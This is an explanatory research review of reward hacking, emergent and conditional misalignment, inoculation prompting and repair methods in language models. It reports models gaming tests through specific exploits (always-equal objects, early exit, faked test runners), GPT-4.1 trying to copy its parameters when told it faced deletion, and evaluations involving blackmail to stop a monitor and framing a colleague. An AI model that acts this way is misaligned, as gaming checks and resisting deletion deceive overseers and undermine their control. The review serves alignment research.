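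The researchers also tested a version of GRAFT for SFT on the larger Qwen3-32B. They trained it on records of coding work, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating records. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model did so on none of 99 tasks. A model trained on perfectly filtered records cheated on about 30%, the same as a model with no extra training. Filtering had kept the model from learning new cheating but had not reduced its existing ability to cheat. Without that prompt, most methods kept cheating below about 5%, and the differences between them were unclear.

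GRAFT has to be in place before the training that might teach the cheating, so it cannot repair a model that already cheats.

### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

In 2025, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues found a case where filtering training data down to honest examples did not teach a model honesty. They gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the only way to pass every test was to add a special case for it. When the researchers also instructed the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, it cheated 28% of the time.

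The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and discarded those that involved cheating, which left 146 honest answers. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers, once with the original instruction in the prompt and once without it. Training with the instruction reduced cheating on new problems of the same kind, while training without it increased cheating, even though every program in the training set was honest.

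The researchers attribute the cheating to the reasoning included in the answers, which the instruction had influenced. Half of the answers mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noticed that one was wrong. Training on these answers without the instruction taught the model to think about passing the tests even when nobody had asked it to. That made cheating more likely, and the honest endings did not fully offset this.

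Training on the same answers increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. A model that already reasons about gaming the tests has less to learn from the reasoning in the answers than from the honest programs. But every model cheated more when trained without the instruction than with it.

One objection to the experiment was that the language model used to judge answers could have missed some cheats. Azarbal replied that she had read many of the answers herself and removed two or three missed cheats, and that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another objection was that filtering may have favoured problems where cheating was difficult, so that the surviving answers contained discussion of cheating but no workable way to do it. Choosing from ten answers per problem reduces this bias but doesn't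 remove it, because a problem still drops out if all ten answers are cheats.

A third objection was to the claim that training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as training on dishonest answers with it. The dishonest answers could have taught the model only to follow an instruction to cheat, which would make them a weak comparison. This objection doesn't affect the main result, which came from two training runs that both used honest answers.

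Several readers asked for a run without the reasoning, using only the finished programs. If the increase disappeared, the reasoning would be the cause. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it. The researchers doubt that this effect explains why current leading models cheat.

A model can also learn an unsafe tendency from data that shows no sign of it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting an account when it could have suspended it. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as listing files, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned anything destructive. A student model trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training.

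The size of the effect is uncertain, since the rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. The filter may also have contributed to the effect, because it removed between about 40% and 85% of this teacher's plans but almost none from harmless teachers. The remaining plans could together contain a pattern that no single plan shows. Even so, Dang and colleagues give developers a reason to check which model wrote their examples as well as what the examples contain.

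### What changes to the data can add

Removing bad examples worked in Countdown partly because the researchers could find all of them. Developers usually find only some. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) tested what to do in that case, using equal numbers of ordinary chats and bad medical answers. A model trained on the full mixture gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of unrelated questions. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers only reduced this to 26.8%, while replacing the same quarter with correct answers reduced it to 19.5%.

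Dilution alone doesn't explain the difference. Deleting half of the bad answers cut their share of the training set to 33%, while correcting a quarter cut it only to 37.5%. Yet misalignment was 26.3% after the deletion and 19.5% after the correction, so the correct answers evidently taught the model something that removing bad ones did not. In a similar test on examples of reward hacking, correction also did better than deletion, but the result fell short of the stricter standard that Epifano had set in advance.

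Xiaomi's developers used corrections in a similar way for *MiMo-V2.6*. They had noticed a tendency to cheat in early experiments, so they took real cases and rewrote the reasoning to correct the original mistake explicitly while keeping it recognisable. They added these examples before RL and report that the model's alignment improved, though they also kept searching the RL environments for flaws.

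A reward based on the final answer can't be used to rewrite the reasoning. It gives two correct programs the same score, even if the model wrote one of them after planning to fool the test. Training examples can treat the two differently. They can also show a model honest behaviour that it has stopped trying, whereas RL can reinforce that behaviour only after the model tries it.

Before RL, filtering and correcting examples can keep a model from learning to cheat by imitation, even if the reward still has a flaw. These methods help less once RL has begun, because the model is then learning from its own attempts. A model that can discover the flaw unaided needs a better reward or environment, even if its examples were clean. After training, deleting old examples has no effect unless developers train the model again, but training on new examples can still help. Epifano found that a short round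 of training on correct medical answers reduced misalignment in already misaligned models by 12.5 percentage points more than the same amount of training on ordinary chat. The corrections did not have to answer the same questions as the bad examples.

The Countdown work still lacks a comparison of ways to fix the model that cheats on 96% of puzzles. Researchers could correct the reward for one copy of the model, train a second on corrected examples, and do both with a third, then test all three on HumanEval and the puzzles.

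## Insecure-code models after retraining on good behaviour

The Countdown work lacks a repair test, but several groups have run this kind of test on models that had learned to write insecure code. These models had then begun giving harmful answers about subjects unrelated to programming. Retraining on good behaviour removed nearly all the harmful answers, but a few came back when a prompt resembled the original coding data.

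### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer. Every answer contained a security vulnerability that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although its training examples contained nothing of the kind. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

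Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. The rate rose to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks, so the behaviour was broad but depended on context from the start.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the same requests with secure programs. The other kept the insecure programs, but the users asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set caused broad misalignment on the standard questions. Since the second set contained the same insecure programs, the damage seems to depend on what an answer implies about the assistant giving it. Secretly adding a vulnerability to a user's program suggests malice in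 a way that supplying one to a teacher who asked for it doesn't.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. But Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, produced the effect in much smaller models by training them on bad advice, so the data matters as well as the model.

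### The persona explanation

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's explanation. The researchers first showed that training on wrong advice in any of eight fields had the same effect as training on insecure code. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

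They then compared the model's internal activity before and after such training, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into many separate features. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen on the test questions, and tested each by adding it to the model's activity or subtracting it. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest responded, in ordinary text, to the speech of morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers rarer. Several of the other features related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

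In the proposed explanation, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its first training on large amounts of text. Fine-tuning on bad answers then rewards any change that makes those answers more likely, and strengthening a malicious or sarcastic character makes all of them more likely at once. That character also affects the model's answers about money, politics and medicine. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task, and how that person might behave elsewhere. In the toy model, this character would be part of the shared term, g.

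*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the standard GPT-4o and a version without safety training on bad answers, both became about equally misaligned.

The persona account is also incomplete. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the bad examples' task, such as giving advice or summarising, than to prompts that shared their subject. A single persona that behaved the same way everywhere would not produce this pattern.

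### Retraining with a few good examples

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on secure ones. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, which the researchers traced to a single ambiguous answer. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice, unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5%.

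This is good evidence against the idea that a tendency becomes hard to remove once it has generalised. If narrow bad data can strengthen a character that affects everything the model does, good data that is just as narrow can weaken it.

When the researchers tested a wider range of misbehaviour, they found that retraining had made every kind less common, but some kinds remained above their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. In the toy model, retraining on health advice would lower g but leave much of a, the term specific to coding, in place.

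Askin and colleagues tested how much the choice of good data matters. They built twelve data sets by combining three subjects with four tasks, trained models to be misaligned on each, and retrained those models on good answers from every set in turn. Most of the good sets brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. The test prompts were spread evenly over the four tasks, so a quarter of them shared the task of the bad examples. If much misalignment had remained on that task, the average would have been noticeably higher, but a remnant of a fraction of one per cent would not have had that effect.

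Very fast recoveries warrant some scepticism. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to restore the model, and it then stayed well behaved through a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, much of the apparent speed disappeared and they could misalign the restored model again, so part of the apparent improvement in values was apparently a response to longer answers.

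*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that a few steps of harmful fine-tuning can bring broad misalignment back after a repair. The longer the first harmful training had lasted, the faster the model relearned. Beigi and colleagues saw a similarly quick return to cheating in their coding model. However, models adapt faster to any kind of data they have been trained on before. Fast relearning shows that the earlier training left a trace, but the trace may not affect the model's behaviour until someone trains it on bad examples again.

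### A coding prompt after 10,000 good examples

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a change of prompt alone could still bring out bad behaviour after retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chats. The users' requests came from a public Anthropic data set, and GPT-4.1 wrote helpful and harmless answers.

The researchers asked each model eight of Betley's questions, 100 times each, and repeated the procedure with three separately trained copies. Another model scored the answers for coherence and harm. The researchers asked the questions both on their own and with an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. Nothing in the instruction is harmful, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with it.

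After retraining on 10,000 good chats, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions and scored about as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But with the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt shares features with the harmful training data. They found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and, after as many as 43,000 good examples, in DeepSeek-V3.1. It also appeared when the good chats came from a different source.

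The retraining may have worked. The 0.41% rate is less than a hundredth of the 65% combined rate with a coding cue in Betley's experiment. The test questions were also chosen to invite bad answers, so the rate in everyday programming would probably be lower still. But the retraining may also have left part of the tendency in place and made it harder to find, since a developer who asked only the plain questions would have seen almost nothing.

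A rough calculation with log-odds, the scale used in the toy model, helps to reconcile the two.

| Stage | Plain questions | With a coding cue | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| After insecure code | 20% | 65% | 2.0 |
| After 10,000 good chats | about 0.04% | 0.41% | 2.3 |

Retraining lowered the log-odds by a little over 6 in both columns, so the gap between them hardly changed. The coding cue made bad answers much more likely before retraining and still did afterwards, but from a much lower baseline. The tenfold difference is therefore not evidence that retraining worked badly on coding prompts. In the toy model, almost all of the correction was to g, which makes sense because the good examples were chats and gave the model little practice at behaving well in a coding context.

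The calculation is approximate. The figures in its first row come from the original experiment, which used different coding cues. The figures in the second row are based on very few bad answers. The 0.41% rate corresponds to about ten bad answers out of at most 2,400, and the rate for plain questions corresponds to about one.

Good examples that involve code might close the gap. Wang and colleagues retrained on secure code but measured misalignment mainly with plain questions. Dubiński and colleagues included coding cues in their tests but retrained only on chats. In CoinRun, too, training had to vary the relevant feature.

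### Good examples mixed in from the start

Developers are much more likely to let a few bad examples slip into a large, mostly good data set than to train a model on purely bad data and repair it afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by mixing the insecure code with good chats before training, which gave a worse result than training on the insecure code first and retraining afterwards.

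Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 no more than about 2.1%. Misaligned answers were much more common with the Python instruction.

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, Python instruction | GPT-4.1, Python instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

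Diluting the bad data from 90% to 20% made little difference to GPT-4o when the cue was present. Models trained with only 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment. On individual questions, the misalignment rate sometimes peaked at an intermediate share of bad data and then fell. The researchers confirmed this pattern with extra training runs but could not fully explain it.

Every bad example in this kind of mixture involves code and every good one is a conversation, so a model can fit all its training data by behaving badly in code and well in chat. Training also keeps reinforcing the bad behaviour in code until the end. When the good chats come afterwards, that reinforcement has stopped, which is probably why much less of the bad behaviour remained in that case.

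Making the good examples look more like the bad ones didn't eliminate the misalignment. In another experiment, all the training data were recipes, and a recipe included a poisonous ingredient only if the dish contained fish or seafood. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. The subject of fish had become the cue for misaligned answers, even though the questions had nothing to do with cooking.

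The bad answers also went well beyond the training data. The models gave the usual range of emergently misaligned answers, though only when the prompt resembled the training data. If they had memorised a narrow habit, they would only have put poison in their fish recipes. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both the model's general behaviour and its responses to particular features of the prompt, and that the usual repairs mostly affect the general behaviour.

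### Side effects of inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting deliberately makes a model's behaviour depend on context. A model trained this way often behaves well once developers remove the training instruction, but that instruction can then trigger bad behaviour, and so can other prompts that look harmless.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that described it as a malicious, evil assistant. Without a prompt, the model behaved well. It gave misaligned answers when told that it was a truth-seeking AI, and gave more of them when told to speak its mind without worrying about political correctness. The rate was as high as 31%, depending on the prompt. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

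They also revisited Betley's teaching examples, in which users request insecure code for a class. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 still did well on the plain questions. When the researchers put the same questions in a classroom setting, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, even though they had specified that the answer should contain no deliberate errors. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

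The triggers can be hard to guess. In one experiment, the training data included 90 examples in which the answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography and the questions always asked for an unusual answer format. When asked its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation answered that it was Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculating other models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing almost entirely suppressed this answer in most of them, but repeating the instruction brought it back nearly 100% of the time. Telling a model *never* to adopt an unexpected character could also bring it back. A different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, worked much better, and only close paraphrases of it acted as triggers.

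*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In two sizes of Qwen2.5, a prompt was more likely to revive the behaviour if it put the model into an internal state similar to the one the training prompt produced. Similar wording predicted revival less well. The evidence is a correlation from two behaviours, so it doesn't establish that the internal state causes the revival.

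#### Training on a model's own answers

Most of these experiments trained a model on answers that another model had written. Dubiński's team suspected that training a model on its own answers would do less harm. If a prompt already leads a model to give a bad answer, training on that answer with the same prompt changes the model little.

To test this, the researchers told models to answer trivia questions wrongly on purpose, then trained on those answers. They ran similar tests with insecure code and bad security advice that users requested for a class. The table shows how often answers were misaligned when a prompt after training repeated the trivia instruction or resembled the request for a class.

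| Model and training data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a class | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for a class | 11.6% | 0% |

Qwen3-32B is the exception, though perhaps only a partial one. The researchers also sorted trivia answers from five models by how unlikely each answer was for the model being trained. Qwen gave misaligned answers 2.7% of the time after training on the most likely answers and 15.8% after training on much less likely ones. For DeepSeek, the rates were 0.2% and 8.7%.

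Including the written reasoning that led to each wrong answer also lowered DeepSeek's rate to 3.1%, but Qwen's stayed at 17%. The reasoning typically explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, which gave the behaviour an innocent motive.

#### Making the boundary firmer

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, found a way to reduce these side effects. Ordinary inoculation attaches the request for bad behaviour to every training example, so the model never sees what to do without it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues instead paired the 5% of examples known to be clean with varied ordinary prompts, and repeated those examples until they made up a quarter of the training. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

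In all six tests, when the models weren't asked for the unwanted behaviour, they showed it less often than models given ordinary inoculation. They still misbehaved when asked to. Mistakenly sorting a bad example as clean substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, while inoculating a clean example did little harm, so inoculating is the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example.

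Inoculating earlier in training doesn't avoid the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes teaching a model a "quarantine" word before fine-tuning, so the word could mark the bad examples. The model still often gave misaligned answers when prompts replaced the word with ordinary English synonyms or said that the model was not in quarantine.

### Beneficial traits trained before the harm

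The repairs so far used supervised fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe work at OpenAI that used reinforcement learning (RL) to reward good behaviour directly. They wrote synthetic conversations that tested fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in twelve fields. Each conversation had criteria for scoring the model's answer. These conversations made up 5% of the RL data. They also trained a comparison model on standard data alone, using the same amount of computing power.

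The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety and usefulness, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant gains on a representative set of ten evaluations, so the effect came from the reward rather than the subject matter.

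Good behaviour learned in a single field also spread to others. When the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding cheats on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, though it still cheated often. This is the reverse of conditional misalignment, since behaviour learned in health conversations carried over to code.

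Some of the improvement involved greater caution. The trait model refused or partly refused 23.9% of the requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered.

To see whether the trait model's good behaviour would last, researchers fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. They did the same to a model that had not yet been through RL.

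| Evaluation | Drop in score without RL | Drop in score after trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health advice) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad health advice, but the damage spread much less in the trait model. This may not be due to the trait training, because the comparison model here had received no RL, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary RL might have protected it equally well.

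The experiment also provides limited evidence about repair, because the good training came before the harmful training. It tested protection against a tendency that the model had not yet acquired. The broader improvements are ambiguous too, because the trait data was present throughout RL and could have stopped bad habits from forming, weakened existing ones, or both. Nobody in this work applied trait RL to a model that already had an established tendency, such as the one trained on insecure code.

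Trait RL might still be a promising way to repair that model, because the good behaviour it trained carried over from one context to another, whereas after the chats in Dubiński's experiment the model still behaved worse on coding prompts than on plain ones. But the 53 evaluations were not designed to resemble particular harmful training data, so they would probably have missed remaining bad behaviour like that revealed by the Python instruction.

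### How far earlier training carries

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested how long any protection from training good traits lasts when that training happens even earlier, during midtraining. This stage comes after a model has learned from general text and before it learns to act as an assistant.

The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action in a difficult situation. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that choose the wrong action, and gave a third copy neither set. All three copies then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, which included no safety training.

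On multiple-choice questions about fictional situations similar to those in the documents, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the better action most often, and the copy trained on documents about misbehaving ones chose it least often. In more realistic chats, these two copies scored about the same on most evaluations, and both did at least as well as the third. The models' average scores did not differ significantly on tasks that required tools.

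This weakens the case for early protection, at least through stories about AIs. It equally weakens the fear that early bad influences will persist, since the copy with the bad examples did no worse on realistic tasks after ordinary training. A difference remained only on a test that closely resembled the documents, much as the remaining effect of training on insecure code appeared mainly in prompts that resembled code.

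The two kinds of training differ too much to compare directly. Stories about how other AIs behave may affect a model less than examples of its own answers, or rewards for them. OpenAI also tried only one collection of documents and one stage of training, so the effects of other forms of early training could last longer.

### Learning from examples and learning from a reward

The insecure-code models learned by imitating examples that the researchers had deliberately made bad. There was no reward flaw to exploit or patch. The experiments show what retraining can do to a broad tendency once a model has it. They cannot show that a flawed reward would produce such a tendency, or that correcting the reward would leave some of it in place in the same way.

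Rewards can also cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by RL with a grader that favoured insecure code or wrong advice. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is only a number and gave it no bad text to copy. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona. But the grader rewarded what its designers had asked for, so this case differs from a model discovering a flaw for itself. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers have reported broad misalignment after real reward hacking in RL.

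RL also trains a model on its own answers. The results with inoculation suggest that this might leave less of the tendency in place, but the results without inoculation are mixed. When GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with no innocent explanation, it gave misaligned answers 28.7% of the time if it had written the programs itself, compared with 57.7% if another model had written them. With bad security advice, the rate was higher for its own answers (76.8%) than for another model's (56.3%).

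The repairs also cover different contexts. Dubiński's models received good examples in chat, and the misbehaviour that remained appeared in prompts that resembled code. A developer who corrects a flawed coding reward and continues training gives the model plenty of practice at behaving well in code but none in conversation. Any misbehaviour that survives that repair is more likely to appear in tasks that the corrected reward never covers.

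## Whether coding agents learn separate tricks or a general tendency

The insecure-code models acquired a broad tendency from deliberately bad examples. A patch could leave such a tendency in a coding agent only if the agent had first acquired one by exploiting its reward. The evidence for this is mixed. Models that learn to exploit some tasks usually exploit others, but only some also misbehave where there is nothing to exploit.

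### Harmless exploits as training examples

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, taught models to exploit flaws in grading methods without showing them anything harmful. Their data set contains 1,073 short exchanges covering 35 kinds of task, such as writing a poem, an email or a simple function. In each exchange, the user explains how they will grade the answer, such as by checking for polite phrases or running a few tests, and the assistant writes a poor answer that scores well. GPT-4o wrote the exchanges, and a filter removed any in which the assistant lied or gave dangerous advice. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on the rest.

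The trained models exploited new tasks too, scoring above both sets of comparison models on five of seven tests. Some tests needed tricks like those in the training data, such as repeating a key phrase. Others let the model choose who would grade it or write its own reward function. The trained models tended to prefer graders who would overlook poor work, and to write functions that always gave the maximum score. Every training prompt stated a grading rule, so the models could have learned only to take such rules literally, but that wouldn't explain a preference for careless graders.

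The researchers also had a trained model play chess in an environment where it could fake a victory by reading the chess program's code, finding a weakness and carrying out a plan in several stages. Training on the exploits had made the model much more inclined to cheat, but no better at it. It tried to cheat in 94% of games, and did so about as readily when nobody suggested it. When the prompt told models to cheat, the trained model succeeded in 8% of games, compared with 27% before training. A model trained on honest short answers had a similar problem, so the loss of skill probably came from training on single replies.

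GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to grading. It wrote fantasies about running a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands, and sometimes tried to copy its parameters when told it faced deletion. It generally gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code or bad medical advice, but it was more likely to try to copy itself.

When Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 only on the coding tasks, this wider misbehaviour did not appear. Training on insecure code alone had caused it, but insecure code puts the user at risk, whereas a function that merely passes a few tests does little harm. The result gives some reason to think that learning to exploit coding rewards is less damaging than learning to exploit rewards for many kinds of task. However, the result comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on simple tasks, while coding agents usually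 discover exploits through reinforcement learning (RL).

### Reinforcement learning with three known exploits

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to exploit its own coding environments during RL became broadly misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), using models and training environments that anyone can inspect. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS on programming problems that could be exploited in three ways. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, exit before the tests ran, or add a file that changed how the tests reported their results.

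In some runs, the researchers described the exploits in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In others, they first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits, then gave no hints in the prompts during RL. With hints in the prompt, all four models learned to exploit under most training settings. With documents alone, the two Olmo models did, but not the two GPT-OSS models. The models had learned the facts from the documents, since they now named the specific exploits in 25–30% of answers about reward hacking, up from 0–7%. But before RL, they rarely used an exploit unless the prompt encouraged it.

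Golechha and colleagues then measured wider misbehaviour with six tests and averaged the rates. Two of the tests gave the model a job and a reason to misbehave. In Monitor Disruption, the model learns that a company is about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and it has information it could use as blackmail to stop the installation. In Frame Colleague, it is a trading assistant whose role will expand if one more human manager is found to have broken financial rules, and it can invent the evidence. The table shows the runs in which the model learned from documents to exploit reward flaws.

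| Model and run | Average of six tests | Betley's open questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the worst of these runs, Frame Colleague contributed 10.8 of the 12.8 percentage points. The only run in the study with a higher average, 14.8%, combined documents and hints by mistake, and its model framed the colleague 71% of the time. A model with a thoroughly bad character would probably have done worse on the open questions too. Frame Colleague resembles an exploit more closely than those questions do, because it offers a visible benefit for faking a result.

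To separate the effect of exploiting from that of RL in general, the researchers repeated the training with the exploits disabled. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more after learning to exploit than after the comparison training. The difference in average misbehaviour was less clear for the worst Olmo 7B run, because the comparison model had also become somewhat worse. The increase on Frame Colleague was significant for both sizes. GPT-OSS-120B barely changed when it learned from hints, and its average misbehaviour fell in the runs that combined hints with documents.

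These averages are low compared with GPT-4o's rates after fine-tuning on insecure code, partly because the models and tests differ. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on that code, its average rose by only about 4 points. Exploiting a reward therefore harmed this model about as much as training on examples known to cause broad misalignment.

*Shallow Beliefs* reports a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. The prompt described two exploits, and the model trained for only 24 steps with four problems per step. Its score for wider misbehaviour, which combined Monitor Disruption, Frame Colleague and an automated audit, rose as the model began to use the exploits. The score did not rise in runs where the model never learned to use them or where the researchers had closed the flaws. Exploiting the flaws is therefore the likely cause, although the researchers tested only one model in one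 environment.

### Exploiting that spread without wider misbehaviour

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov got a very different result with two larger open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. They never told the models about exploits in documents or prompts, so the models had to find them during RL. They also used a wider range of coding environments so that a model couldn't just memorise two or three exploits.

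In one environment, the tests varied so that no single exploit would work on every task. They shared only the requirement that a command finish with a code meaning success. Both models, GPT-OSS and Kimi, still found a universal exploit by replacing the program that ran the commands with a dummy that always returned this code. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so, while Kimi never announced that it was going to cheat.

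The models' exploitative behaviour then spread to environments the researchers had kept out of training. The trained models tried to exploit tasks from School of Reward Hacks, coding problems with impossible tests, and a chess game much more often than the original models. In another new environment, the researchers expected a model to speed up a calculation by taking more processors than it was allowed. It mostly found a different exploit, doing the long calculations before the timer started and reusing the results.

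But the models missed exploits the researchers thought were obvious. They usually tried their first idea and then stopped. In a maze task, a model could have searched the computer's files and found the one that calculated its reward. It seldom looked, but when it found the file, it gamed the reward.

Wider misbehaviour stayed near zero, with no meaningful change on Betley's questions, the six tests from Anthropic's work or an automated audit. Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption, but it had also done so before training.

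The researchers even tried to provoke broad misalignment. Partway through training, they began telling the model in its prompt that reward hacking was profoundly unsafe and that it must never do it. A model that kept exploiting would then be defying an explicit moral instruction, which might teach it to see itself as bad. Rewards and exploiting dipped briefly and then recovered. The models never mentioned the instruction in the reasoning the researchers read, and their scores for wider misbehaviour barely changed.

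Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of exploits and a slight preference for using them over attempting tasks honestly. They argue that a general drive for reward would have produced fairly even gains wherever a model could game its score, but the gains were large in some environments and absent in others.

The uneven gains are weaker evidence against such a drive than they seem. A model that was strongly inclined to seek reward but bad at searching for exploits would cheat only where an exploit was easy to find. The maze results fit that explanation as well as they fit a set of separate tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that limited ability may explain part of the pattern, and that a small penalty on long answers during training may have discouraged the models from exploring. The near-zero results on the other tests are harder to explain this way, because giving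 a harmful answer to an open question requires no search.

### Rival explanations for the different results

Four RL experiments on coding tasks with deliberately exploitable grading measured wider misbehaviour.

| Experiment | Models | Exploits | Information given about them | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shallow Beliefs* | Llama-3.3-70B | 2 | Hints or documents | Clear increase |
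| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | 3 | Hints, documents or both | Uneven increase |
| Beigi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 3 | None | Increased during training |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B | Many | None | Near zero |

One possible explanation is that Kimi and GPT-OSS are unusually resistant. Yudelson and Ivanov doubt this because both models became broadly misaligned after SFT on insecure code. However, GPT-OSS-120B also changed least in the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, so the two teams' results agree on the only model they both tested. A model might be vulnerable to bad examples written by someone else but resistant when it trains on its own attempts. OpenAI had finished training GPT-OSS before either team began, whereas the Olmo models had been through only the supervised stages. Earlier training in good behaviour could have protected GPT-OSS,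 though Llama-3.3-70B had also completed its ordinary training and still became misaligned.

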